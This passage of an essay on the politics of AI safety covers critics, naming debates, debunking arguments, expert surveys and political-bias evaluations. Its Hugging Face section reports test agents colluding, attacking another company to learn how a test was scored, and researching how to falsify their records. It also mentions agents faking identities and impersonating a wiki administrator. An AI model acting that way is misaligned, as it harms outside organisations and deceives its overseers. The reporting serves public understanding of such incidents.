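Some safety advocates agree with part of the critics' case. The most forceful is Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). His essay *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), published in the online magazine AI Frontiers five days before Trump's "hoax" posts, argues that utilitarians in the AI companies, many with roots in effective altruism, might one day risk human extinction for the sake of happy machines.

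He is criticizing total utilitarianism, the theory that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing across all beings that can feel. Suppose AI systems became able to feel, and one of them got ten times as much pleasure as a person from the same amount of electricity. Under the theory, we should give the electricity to the AI, and keep doing so until people had none. Philosophers call such a creature a "utility monster" and usually treat it as an objection to the theory. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom renamed it a "super-beneficiary" in a paper on digital minds, and described a compromise that would give such beings 99.99 per cent of all resources and humans the remaining 0.01 per cent.

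Hendrycks imagines a country whose citizens vote to keep humans in charge of everything. A utilitarian who thinks this will prevent an enormous amount of AI happiness might be tempted to release systems able to overrule the voters, and might accept some risk of extinction in doing so. Hendrycks doesn't claim that the utilitarians he names want people to die out. He adds that Bostrom's institute sometimes distinguished risks to "earth-originating intelligent life" from risks to humans in particular. A future in which blissful AIs replaced us would be a disaster only in the second sense. Hendrycks quotes Torres approvingly on this point, which is unusual for someone who leads an AI safety organisation.

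Hendrycks's evidence about the companies is weaker than his philosophical argument. Some of it is guesswork by one Berkeley researcher, Andrew Critch, who estimates that about 10 per cent of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI will be morally superior, and that about 5 per cent accept it because AI will be fitter to survive. Much of the rest consists of marriages, a shared house and old jobs, the kind of link that the Stanford Review used to allege a conspiracy. Hendrycks also quotes a researcher who preferred an AI takeover to a human one, but he acknowledges that the researcher was comparing it with rule by a single person, so the quotation is little evidence of a preference for AI rule over democracy.

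Hendrycks calls utilitarian influence an "insider threat" and suggests that the government may need to block it once AI can do most AI research. Until then, he would like AIs to follow something closer to common sense, such as Eigenism, a theory that people should care about others in proportion to how closely connected they are. The EA Forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* called the criticism well informed and said effective altruists had to be able to answer it. One commenter replied that Hendrycks treats an unwelcome conclusion as proof that impartiality is wrong, and that slave owners wouldn't have welcomed the conclusions of impartiality either. Another feared that Eigenism would excuse sexism and racism, since people often feel closer to those like themselves.

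His remedy is also politically risky. If officials could remove people's influence over AI because of their moral philosophy, they would be policing opinion, which critics such as Andreessen accuse the safety movement of doing. A later administration could apply the same test to Hendrycks.

Williams shares the worry about handing the future to AI, but the humanists he wants to lead the campaign would need their own donors, since effective altruists have funded so much of the field. They might also find it hard to avoid the effective altruist label. In 2024 Hendrycks and CAIS promoted SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. *The past and future of AI safety*, written by an opponent, says they drafted it "in all but name" and puts them on the effective altruist side.

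### New names

Changing the vocabulary might be easier. Governments have tried replacing "safety" with "security", and much of the British institute's testing survived the change of name, which is some evidence for the tactic. But the institute's work on bias did not, and nobody knows whether the institute would have survived under the old name. "Security" also suggests an enemy, such as a hacker or a hostile state, so it is less suited to a system that goes wrong by itself.

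Yudkowsky and others on social media began saying "AI notkilleveryoneism" because people were using both "safety" and "alignment" for matters such as offensive language. The term is deliberately clumsy and hard to mistake for content moderation. But governments seem unlikely to use it officially, and anyone who uses it has more or less accepted the label "doomer".

A more serious objection to the word "alignment" is that people disagree deeply about ethics, so nobody can keep a promise to align AI with human values. A chatbot that thousands of companies use for different purposes also has no single designer's intention to follow. If people mainly want humans to keep control of their future, the field could say "AI safety" or "AI control" instead.

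Control and alignment are different kinds of work. Control researchers assume that a model may be hostile and build monitoring and restrictions that would work even if it is, while alignment researchers try to produce a model that doesn't need them. The term "safety" has problems too, because it covers more than existential risk. An AI that never tried to take over but killed a few thousand people a year through its mistakes would not be an existential risk, but hardly anyone would call it safe.

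Opponents also notice when the field changes its terms. In 2024 the critic of SB 1047 was already complaining that effective altruists had begun "reframing the arguments" for legislation. A new name is easiest to defend when the work has changed too. Otherwise people will probably associate the new name with the same things as the old one, as they did with "alignment" after Andreessen tied it to content moderation.

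### Staying out of other causes

*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that safety advocates make their warnings less believable when they argue online about housing, feminism and the Middle East. It compares them to an astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2035. She warns Congress and raises money, but between television appearances she posts constantly about zoning reform. Even people who agree with her about zoning will start to wonder whether the asteroid is real.

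The writer accepts that "AI safety is politics", since nobody can regulate the richest companies on Earth or sign treaties with rivals without it, but argues that advocates should do only this political work and drop what the writer calls "hobby politics". On this view, their organisations should take no official position on other issues, people in public roles should keep their other causes to themselves, and the movement should cultivate champions in both parties.

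The writer cites climate change as a warning. Campaigners appealed to everyone with a message about saving the planet for our children, but the issue still came to be seen as left-wing. Industries that stood to lose money spent decades portraying it that way, and the proposed remedies, such as regulation and international agreements, were things the left already liked. Activists then took up many other causes, which confirmed sceptical Republicans' suspicion that climate was one of a package of left-wing causes.

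Other advice on avoiding politicisation emphasises shared evidence. Ozone depletion stayed largely out of party politics, partly because the damage could be clearly measured and industry helped design the solution. AI companies could similarly use standard safety tests and report incidents to a confidential database like aviation's.

This kind of discipline can help only with what advocates say themselves. The Defense Department chose to call its opponents effective altruists, and Trump's comparison of AI risk with climate change did not depend on anyone's posts about zoning. A commenter doubted the climate story, pointing out that about half the prospective voters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, support climate action. Keeping quiet also has a drawback, because an organisation with nothing to say about jobs will struggle to recruit people who are afraid of losing theirs.

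### Building a mass movement

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, a 2026 article in Transformer, a publication on AI politics, recommends nearly the opposite. It argues that the field has tried for years to influence governments through a few well-connected experts, and has left industry lobbyists and populists to appeal to ordinary people ("normies"). At most a couple of hundred people joined a protest outside Anthropic's office in March. By contrast, Leading the Future, a network of pro-AI super PACs, has reported raising more than $75 million.

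The article proposes that advocates join people already worried about jobs, children, surveillance and data centres, and present losing control of AI as the end point of those worries. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, argues that the industry will always have more money, so advocates need allies with power of their own, such as workers and voters. About two years earlier, a survey asked 17 prominent safety experts about the safety community's big mistakes, and insularity was among their main complaints.

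Transformer concedes that there are "no hard numbers" to show that a broader movement would make regulation easier to pass. Anton Leicht, whom it also interviewed, thinks such a movement could do harm. It may attract people who mainly want a ban on data centres or a law on child safety, and existential risk could then fall off the agenda. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a badly run movement could lose both.

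John Sherman's time at CAIS shows how that might happen. CAIS hired him to lead its public engagement, then parted with him a little over two weeks later over clips in which he said the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the laboratories. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut AI down.

In April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about extinction and had reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of the campaign group PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack. The article argues that organised politics gives angry people an alternative to violence, and that decades of climate activism led to few attacks on oil executives. This is plausible, though one arrest can't show whether campaigning prevents violence or encourages it.

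Both sides use climate change as their example. The LessWrong writer cites it as an issue that became partisan, and Transformer cites it as a case of scientists' worries growing into a worldwide movement. Both descriptions are accurate, and a safety movement that copied the climate campaign might both spread worldwide and become partisan.

A mass movement also weakens the claim that AI safety is a technical matter. Bengio wants readers to check his reasoning, while a march impresses politicians by its size. The field can separate technical work from campaigning, as it does when the international report makes no policy recommendations and campaigners write the bills. But this is hard when the same few people do both. In February 2026 Soares and Yudkowsky met Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, at MIRI's offices, and in March Soares spoke at the protest outside Anthropic. A Republican who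 hears about those events may be less likely to see MIRI's arguments as technical.

### Allies on the right and in AI ethics

In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, Woolf reconstructs the closest thing to a test of coalition politics, which came in the summer of 2025. House Republicans had passed a budget bill containing a ten-year moratorium on state regulation of AI. Opponents included Sanders, union leaders, religious conservatives and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, objected that the moratorium would undo a law her state had just passed to protect children. Seventeen Republican governors signed a letter defending the states' powers. Senator Ted Cruz offered to shorten the moratorium to five years, but the compromise collapsed after Bannon and others complained. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision.

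That is a real victory, and no other answer has led to anything comparable. But the coalition was weaker than the vote suggests, since senators who had wanted the moratorium presumably joined the majority once they knew they had lost. Blocking a bill is also easier than passing one. And most of the arguments Woolf reports were about children and states' rights, so the episode shows that a coalition can beat the AI industry, but not that it will act on extinction risk. That August, technology companies and investors, including Meta and Andreessen's firm, pledged $200 million to new super PACs.

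The allies agree on very little else. Joe Allen, who works with Bannon, says it is blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind. Roger McNamee, an investor and critic of the industry, thinks companies talk about existential risk to make their products seem revolutionary, and says there is "no way" to get there from statistics applied to stored data. Bengio and McNamee could vote against the same moratorium, but they disagree too much about superintelligence to write a law on it together.

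Commenters on the LessWrong essay disagreed about which political side to seek as an ally. One favored the left as the natural ally because it already distrusts AI companies, and argued that safety-minded people had gone to work for those companies because of the field's aversion to the left. The essayist replied that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that doesn't work, whereas Republicans hold power and some of them, including Senator Josh Hawley, are seriously worried.

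An alliance with AI ethics researchers would have to overcome years of ill feeling. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, Häggström (2024) recalls a 2022 talk by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just started working on safety at OpenAI. Aaronson had thought the two fields were more or less the same, then found that they "despise each other". Bengio thinks they should unite because both want governments to protect the public from AI companies, and he regrets that their infighting makes this less likely.

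AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, is about as close to a willing partner as the field could expect. Writing on its behalf in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) say they take both long-term and current risks seriously, but they reject "longtermist abstractions" and think that extreme positions about superintelligence lead to bad governance. The two groups could still support the same bill, such as one requiring companies to admit outside auditors. If ethics researchers asked for the auditors to check for racial bias as well, many of the Republicans who helped to defeat the moratorium would probably withdraw their support.

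## Whether origins and resemblances count against the warnings

Many safety researchers answer their critics by saying that whether an AI system is dangerous doesn't depend on who first worried about it. That is true, but most people can't check the arguments about superintelligence for themselves. They have to decide whom to believe, and where a warning came from and how similar warnings turned out are relevant to that decision.

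### The genetic fallacy and debunking arguments

The genetic fallacy means judging a claim by its origin instead of by the reasons for it. In 1932 the physicist Leo Szilard read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs, and the next year he thought of the chain reaction that makes such bombs possible. The idea's link to science fiction didn't make it wrong. The writer C. S. Lewis invented a character called Ezekiel Bulver to mock a related habit, explaining why opponents believe something without first showing that it is false. Anyone who cites the links between transhumanism and eugenics as proof that AI is harmless commits the genetic fallacy. Gebru and Torres mostly avoid it, because they use that history to explain why companies want to build AGI.

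A belief's origin can still undermine it. The philosopher Richard Joyce imagined a pill that makes people believe Napoleon won the battle of Waterloo. A woman who discovers that someone slipped her the pill no longer has any reason to think Napoleon won, though she hasn't learned that he lost. The pill would have given her that belief whatever happened in 1815.

Philosophers call this kind of reasoning a debunking argument, and Guy Kahane set out its general form in 2011. The first premise identifies what caused a belief. The second is that this cause doesn't track the truth, so people would probably hold the belief whether or not it was true. If both premises are right, the belief is unjustified, but it may still be true.

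Critics of AI safety have plenty of evidence that social ties and money shaped the community's beliefs, such as grants, shared houses and years spent on the same forums. They have much less evidence that the community would have sounded the alarm even if AI were safe, which they must also show to debunk the warnings. Shared friends and funders are not enough to discredit a belief, since medical students also learn from people who have them, and what they learn about smoking and cancer is true.

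The close social ties in Berkeley are some evidence of that, because they make a forecast hard to give up. But Yudkowsky's history is evidence against it. He began as an enthusiast for AI, so when he started to warn about it, he gave up a hope and adopted a view his circle had not primed him to hold.

Debunking arguments also tend to apply to the people who make them. The philosopher G. A. Cohen noticed that colleagues who had studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain philosophical distinction, while those who had studied at Harvard tended to reject it. He suspected that he would have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard. The views of an investor who has spent a career among other technology investors are open to much the same doubt as those of a rationalist in Berkeley, since the people around them may have shaped what each believes.

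### What an interested party's word is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how large the discount might be. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the risk of an AI catastrophe is real. Suppose also that a group committed to the cause would issue a warning with probability 0.95 if the risk were real and 0.80 if it weren't. Out of 1,000 equally likely worlds, the group would warn in 95 of the 100 where the risk is real and 720 of the 900 where it isn't. The risk is therefore real in 95 of the 815 worlds with a warning, so hearing one should raise her estimate only to about 12 per cent.

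She then learns of an observation that doesn't depend on the group and is six times as likely if the risk is real, say 60 per cent rather than 10 per cent. That leaves 57 worlds with the risk and 72 without it, so her estimate rises to about 44 per cent.

The warning was nearly worthless as evidence because the group had a 0.80 probability of giving it even if there was no risk. Had that probability been 0.10, the warning alone would have raised her estimate of the risk from 10 per cent to 51 per cent. Much of the argument about effective altruist money and rationalist culture is in effect about how likely such a group is to warn when there is no risk.

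Ten warnings from people who learned their views from one another provide little more evidence than one. If the voter treated them as ten independent pieces of evidence, she would wrongly raise her estimate from 10 per cent to about 38 per cent. A long list of signatures on an open letter is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, unless the signatories reached their views separately.

The same discount applies to people who profit from fast development. Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, has called the risks of AI overblown. ABC News reported that share prices slipped on the morning of Trump's "hoax" posts, because slower development could reduce demand for chips and for materials to build data centres. Suppose an executive in that position would dismiss the danger with probability 0.95 if it were absent and 0.80 if it were real. His dismissal should lower the voter's estimate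 from 10 per cent to just under 9. If she hears both him and the committed group, her estimate returns to 10 per cent.

Statements against the speaker's own interest deserve more weight. On the same numbers, if the committed group announced that there was nothing to fear, her estimate should fall from 10 per cent to below 3 per cent. If the executive declined to dismiss the danger, her estimate should rise to about 31 per cent. Amodei's call for slower development is harder to weigh, because people disagree about whether Anthropic would gain or lose from it.

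None of this applies to arguments that a reader can check. Bengio argues that a clever system will search for loopholes in its rules, and whether that is true doesn't depend on whether he was paid to say it.

### Failed prophecies and accurate warnings

Trump compares AI risk with climate change, and Geraci compares hopes for AI with the apocalypse. In both comparisons, the earlier examples serve as a reference class, a group of similar cases whose record gives a starting estimate for a new one. Insurers reason this way when they charge a 19-year-old driver more than a 50-year-old. The reasoning is sound in principle, and someone who has seen many predictions of doom fail can reasonably start with a low estimate.

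Such failures are easy to find. The American preacher William Miller predicted from the Book of Daniel that Christ would return by 1844, and thousands of his followers waited in vain. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Many people feared nuclear reactors more than coal plants, though coal plants killed far more.

But some warnings proved right. Shortly before Szilard had his idea, Ernest Rutherford, then the leading nuclear physicist, dismissed the prospect of atomic power as "moonshine". In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans could destroy the ozone layer, and eleven years later British scientists reported a hole in it over Antarctica. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets argued against launching *Challenger*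 in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke up soon after lift-off. Trump's comparison with climate warnings weakens his argument, because the world has warmed roughly as climate scientists predicted decades ago.

Choosing the class is difficult. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 2 per cent of popular doomsday predictions came true, along with 30 per cent of technical warnings by specialists. The independent observation from the earlier example would raise the first figure to about 11 per cent and the second to 72 per cent. Two people could agree about the new evidence and still reach very different estimates, because one likens AI researchers to Miller and the other likens them to the rocket engineers.

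Predictions of human extinction, taken alone, are also a misleading reference class. All of them have failed so far, but nobody would be left to record a success, so the record would look the same if humanity had survived only by being very lucky.

A better way to choose is to ask why the earlier forecasts failed and whether the new ones share that fault. Miller relied on a reading of scripture that no experiment could correct. Ehrlich had a mechanism, population growing faster than the food supply, but underestimated how much farmers could increase their harvests. Ehrlich's mistake is more relevant to AI safety, because people who expect catastrophe may also underestimate how well engineers will respond.

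Some AI warnings also come with dates, so readers can check a forecaster's record. The period Amodei gave for his swarm of agents ends in September 2027. If nothing like it looks possible by then, readers will have reason to trust his next forecast less.

### Researchers outside the movement

The largest survey of AI researchers on this question dates from late 2023, when Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group, questioned 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. The median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance that advances in AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power for humanity. When the question mentioned people's inability to control AI, the median was 10 per cent. Depending on the wording, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Yet about two thirds thought good outcomes from superhuman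 AI were more likely than bad ones.

Most of these people belong to no safety organisation, so their answers are better evidence than a letter from MIRI. But only about 15 per cent of the researchers invited took part, and those who worry about AI may have been keener to answer. AI Impacts has also received money from effective altruist funders. And being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting how those systems will affect the world. The survey supports the modest conclusion that many AI researchers are concerned about extinction but few are confident that AI will cause it.

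A smaller survey is more relevant to where the concern comes from. In 2025 Severin Field reported that 78 per cent of the 111 AI experts surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the field's name for the idea behind Bostrom's argument about gathering resources. At least 57 per cent therefore agreed without having heard of one of the movement's basic terms.

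Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas. A safety advocate would say the arguments persuade people who learn them, while a critic would say people who spend time in the community absorb its fears. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

Some of the warnings are older than the movement. In a 1951 lecture, Alan Turing said that people should expect machines to take control at some stage. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener wrote that if we can't easily interfere with a machine once it has started, we had better be sure that the purpose we give it is the one we really want. Neither man could have learned this from Yudkowsky, so their remarks show that someone can arrive at the idea simply by thinking about machines, though they don't show that the danger is real.

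Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work that underlies modern AI, is the best-known recent example. He left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, and has since put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 per cent. He reached this view after a career building the technology, and it reflects badly on his life's work, so the usual debunking explanation doesn't fit him. But Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has called such fears preposterous. He worked for Meta when he said so, which is some reason to discount his view, but his understanding of neural networks didn't come from Meta. When experts of this rank disagree so sharply, neither man's reputation can settle the matter.

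Independently repeated experiments would be better evidence than opinion, but they seem to be scarce. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its main claim. Nine of the ten did discuss their own limitations or remaining risks. One person classified all the papers, and the sample is so small that the true share with independent checks could be as high as 28 per cent. Still, a field that outsiders accuse of believing its own stories particularly needs such checks.

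### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI reading the agents' messages and recorded reasoning.

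OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. The designers had unintentionally given many of them impossible tasks, and these agents began looking for other ways to get a passing score. They divided the work, and one agent handed out hundreds of assignments. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and only secondarily, if at all, at stealing the answers.

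Two of the investigators' findings matter most for the argument about alignment. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and went ahead anyway. They also researched how to falsify the records of what they had done, because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would check how they had reached their answers. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained some falsification, all of it small-scale.

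The agents in this incident apparently understood what people wanted of them, but that didn't stop them. This weakens a common reply to alignment researchers, which is that a system clever enough to be dangerous would understand what people wanted. The incident also makes it hard to keep calling deception and collusion among AI systems purely hypothetical.

The incident is much weaker evidence that AI will destroy humanity. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in METR's account suggests that they sought power for its own sake. They had also been built and set up to hack, so a sceptic could expect something like this from a badly secured test even if AI never threatens anyone's life. The factor of six in the invented example is not an estimate of how strong this evidence is. The incident should change someone's view of extinction a good deal if they had thought agents could not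 behave this way, but hardly at all if they already believed agents could.

Moody (2026), writing on the technology site Techdirt, objects to the word "rogue" because it treats software as a person and hides other issues. That is a fair complaint about headlines, but a duller word would not change what the agents did, and Moody lists other cases. Agents being tested at the British AI Security Institute created fake human identities to deceive people. OpenAI's agents also took over an old German-language wiki and impersonated an administrator there, and OpenAI seems to have known about it for months without telling anyone. A company that invented such incidents for publicity would be unlikely to keep one quiet.

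Anthropic's incidents are more ambiguous. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the real internet. A model that relied on what it was told may have treated the real systems as part of the simulation. Anthropic's first search missed one of the four cases. The company then searched about 481 million records, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found nothing else as serious.

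Anthropic had an obvious interest in blaming the set-up. A critic quoted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) complains that the company told Congress in a letter that the incidents were best explained by the misconfiguration rather than by misaligned goals, and later retreated from the letter.

METR's account should also be treated with some caution. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a building with some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. One of the investigators also called the break-in "a major warning shot" in a personal essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, which was reposted on the EA Forum. A critic could therefore suspect METR of exaggerating the danger to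 please the movement, or of playing it down to please the companies.

METR took no fee from OpenAI, but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of its models for the research. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their drafting decisions. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable, so the exact numbers may be somewhat wrong.

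The main facts don't depend on METR. OpenAI issued its own 37-page account on the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's account drew partly on METR's work, so the two aren't fully independent. But OpenAI and Hugging Face had both disclosed the break-in a month before either account appeared, and OpenAI had little to gain from telling customers that its agents had attacked another company.

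### METR's judgement of the present risk

In October METR staff published a more reassuring judgement. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, misalignment in its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm, and their best guess was that the claim was correct. METR's staff would have been unlikely to write this if they were committed to warning of danger whatever they found, so the review is some evidence against that suspicion. It isn't conclusive, because a convinced pessimist can call today's models safe while expecting disaster from later ones.

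They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, a reason that may not hold as models become more capable. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or to alignment training. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and weren't confident that the company's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

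Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it entirely on Anthropic's internal report, without examining the models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic concedes in its *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes and might recognise tests more often than it thinks. It had also raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

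METR had much more private information for a second review in November, which dealt with AI's growing role in AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold.

These judgements contradict both Trump's word "hoax" and any claim that the models of July 2026 were about to kill everyone, but they provide little evidence about the models of 2028. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators in the Hugging Face case, wrote in a personal capacity that the science of losing control of AI is "nascent" at best. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she explains that researchers have no settled way to measure whether more powerful systems might try to escape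 human control. Good scores on the companies' alignment tests may only mean that training has taught the models to pass them, and critics who are sure that the danger is imaginary have no better test.

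## Whether alignment training makes models partisan

Trump's order on "woke AI" rests on the charge that developers train progressive politics into their models. This is one of the easiest claims in the dispute to measure, because anyone can ask a chatbot political questions, whereas nobody can yet test whether a future AI will escape human control. Most tests place most chatbots to the left of the American centre. How far left depends heavily on how the tester asks, and only part of the slant seems to come from alignment training.

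### Questionnaires

The oldest method is to give a model a political questionnaire written for people. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared models' answers to 1,498 questions from Pew Research polls with the answers of different groups of Americans. Models that developers had adjusted with human feedback gave answers closer to those of liberal, educated and wealthy people than models trained only on text did. One of the adjusted models gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99 per cent, a level of agreement that real groups of voters seldom reach.

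In 2024 David Rozado gave 24 models a series of political tests. All of them, even Elon Musk's Grok, gave largely progressive answers, according to AllSides' *A.I. IS left-wing and biased against conservatives, study confirms* (2024). In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) tested newer models and placed 25 of 26 in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass, a popular online quiz. They also found that closed models were more culturally progressive than models anyone can download.

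Questionnaires usually force a choice, so the results may not predict what a model writes when it has room to explain. For example, a model that has to agree or disagree that the government should regulate corporations more can't answer that it depends on the industry. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referenda.

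The answers also depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave six models 1,540 Pew questions and checked whether each answer was more typical of Democrats or of Republicans. If 60 per cent of Democrats and 50 per cent of Republicans say yes to a question, a model that says yes counts as closer to the Democrats, so the tally measures how often a model sides with a party, but not how extreme it is. All six models were closer to Democrats on 57 to 63 per cent of the questions, and on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 that divided the parties most.

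Törnberg and Schimmel then added a sentence in which the person asking identified as a conservative Republican. On the same 500 questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' answers only 14 to 43 per cent of the time. When the person identified as a progressive Democrat, the figure rose to between 85 and 93 per cent, a much smaller change from the original results. The researchers also asked the models to describe who was asking when the questions gave no political identity, and 94 per cent of the descriptions mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. On a set of especially partisan questions, the models guessed 75 per cent of the time that this person wanted the Democratic answer.

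Some of the slant that questionnaires detect may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to please an imagined professor. That probably doesn't explain all of it, because the answers moved only slightly to the right when the person asking was "an ordinary American" or a retiree who had received a survey in the post.

### Paired prompts

AI companies mostly test longer answers, which are closer to what their customers ask for. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes an evaluation using 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. It was published in November, while the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Each pair contains the same kind of request from opposite political sides, such as an essay in favour of Democratic health policy and another in favour of the Republican one. A model does badly if it writes three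 detailed paragraphs for one party and a few bullet points for the other.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 per cent for even-handedness, Grok 4 scored 96, and Anthropic's two Claude models scored 95 and 94. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89 and Meta's Llama 4 only 66. One of the tested Claude models also did the grading, which raises a concern about bias, but two competitors scored slightly higher than it did, and GPT-5's grades matched its grades on 92 per cent of pairs. Human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 per cent of the time.

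Graders can agree with each other and still be wrong. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5, as a grader, sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. Paired prompts also measure only whether a model treats two requests alike, so a model that argued equally badly for both parties could score well.

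In October 2026 Anthropic announced an even-handedness score of 99 per cent for its Claude 5.5 models. The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run site, examined the claim in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026). It did not find the number of prompt pairs, the grader or the margin of error in what Anthropic had published. The site then tried 36 pairs of mirrored prompts of its own, and an outside model judged two of the Claude models even-handed on 34 to 36 of them. A result of 34 out of 36 is compatible with a true rate of about 82 to 98 per cent, so such a small test can't do much to confirm or refute Anthropic's figure.

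For *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025), OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts, with five versions of each question ranging from angrily liberal through neutral to angrily conservative. It counted five faults as bias: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing to answer without good reason. GPT-5 graded the answers, including those from its own model family, and gave the GPT-5 models bias scores about 30 per cent lower than those of earlier models. Angrily liberal questions reduced the models' objectivity more than angrily conservative ones did.

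OpenAI's result is compatible with Törnberg and Schimmel's finding that models moved much further for a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel measured movement from a starting point already on the left, while OpenAI measured distance from its own written standard of objectivity. A model could therefore agree too eagerly with an angry liberal and still change its answers more for a Republican.

OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 per cent of ChatGPT's actual responses showed any sign of political bias. Most people don't ask ChatGPT about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If one response in 200 were political, an overall rate of 0.01 per cent could mean bias in 2 per cent of the political ones.

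The conservative group MRC Free Speech America (2025) rejected OpenAI's suggestion that bias appears mainly when questions are emotionally charged. The group had asked ChatGPT to say in one word whether Republicans or Democrats were more responsible for that autumn's government shutdown, and considered the question entirely neutral. The wording is calm, but it rules out the answer that both parties share the blame.

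### Ratings by Democrats and Republicans

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall put 30 political questions to 24 models and had 10,007 Americans judge the slant of the answers, comparing them side by side without seeing the models' names. Even many Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left, according to the researchers' summary of the 180,126 assessments, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *New data on the political slant of AI models* (2025). On 18 of the 30 questions, people rated almost every model's answer as left-leaning, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that they saw Gemini as the most neutral and OpenAI's models as the most slanted.

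The Democrats' ratings are the most convincing evidence, since people don't readily notice a slant towards their own side. But ratings measure how an answer seems to readers, and someone who doesn't believe that people are warming the climate may see an accurate answer about it as propaganda. Westwood and his colleagues reduced this problem by choosing mostly questions about trade-offs between values.

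When the researchers told the models to be neutral, the models expressed more ambivalence, people rated the answers as more neutral, and Republicans became modestly more interested in using the models. A single instruction could therefore reduce the perceived slant without retraining. The answers weren't necessarily better, because a chatbot can also seem neutral by hedging when the evidence is clear.

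### The models of 2026

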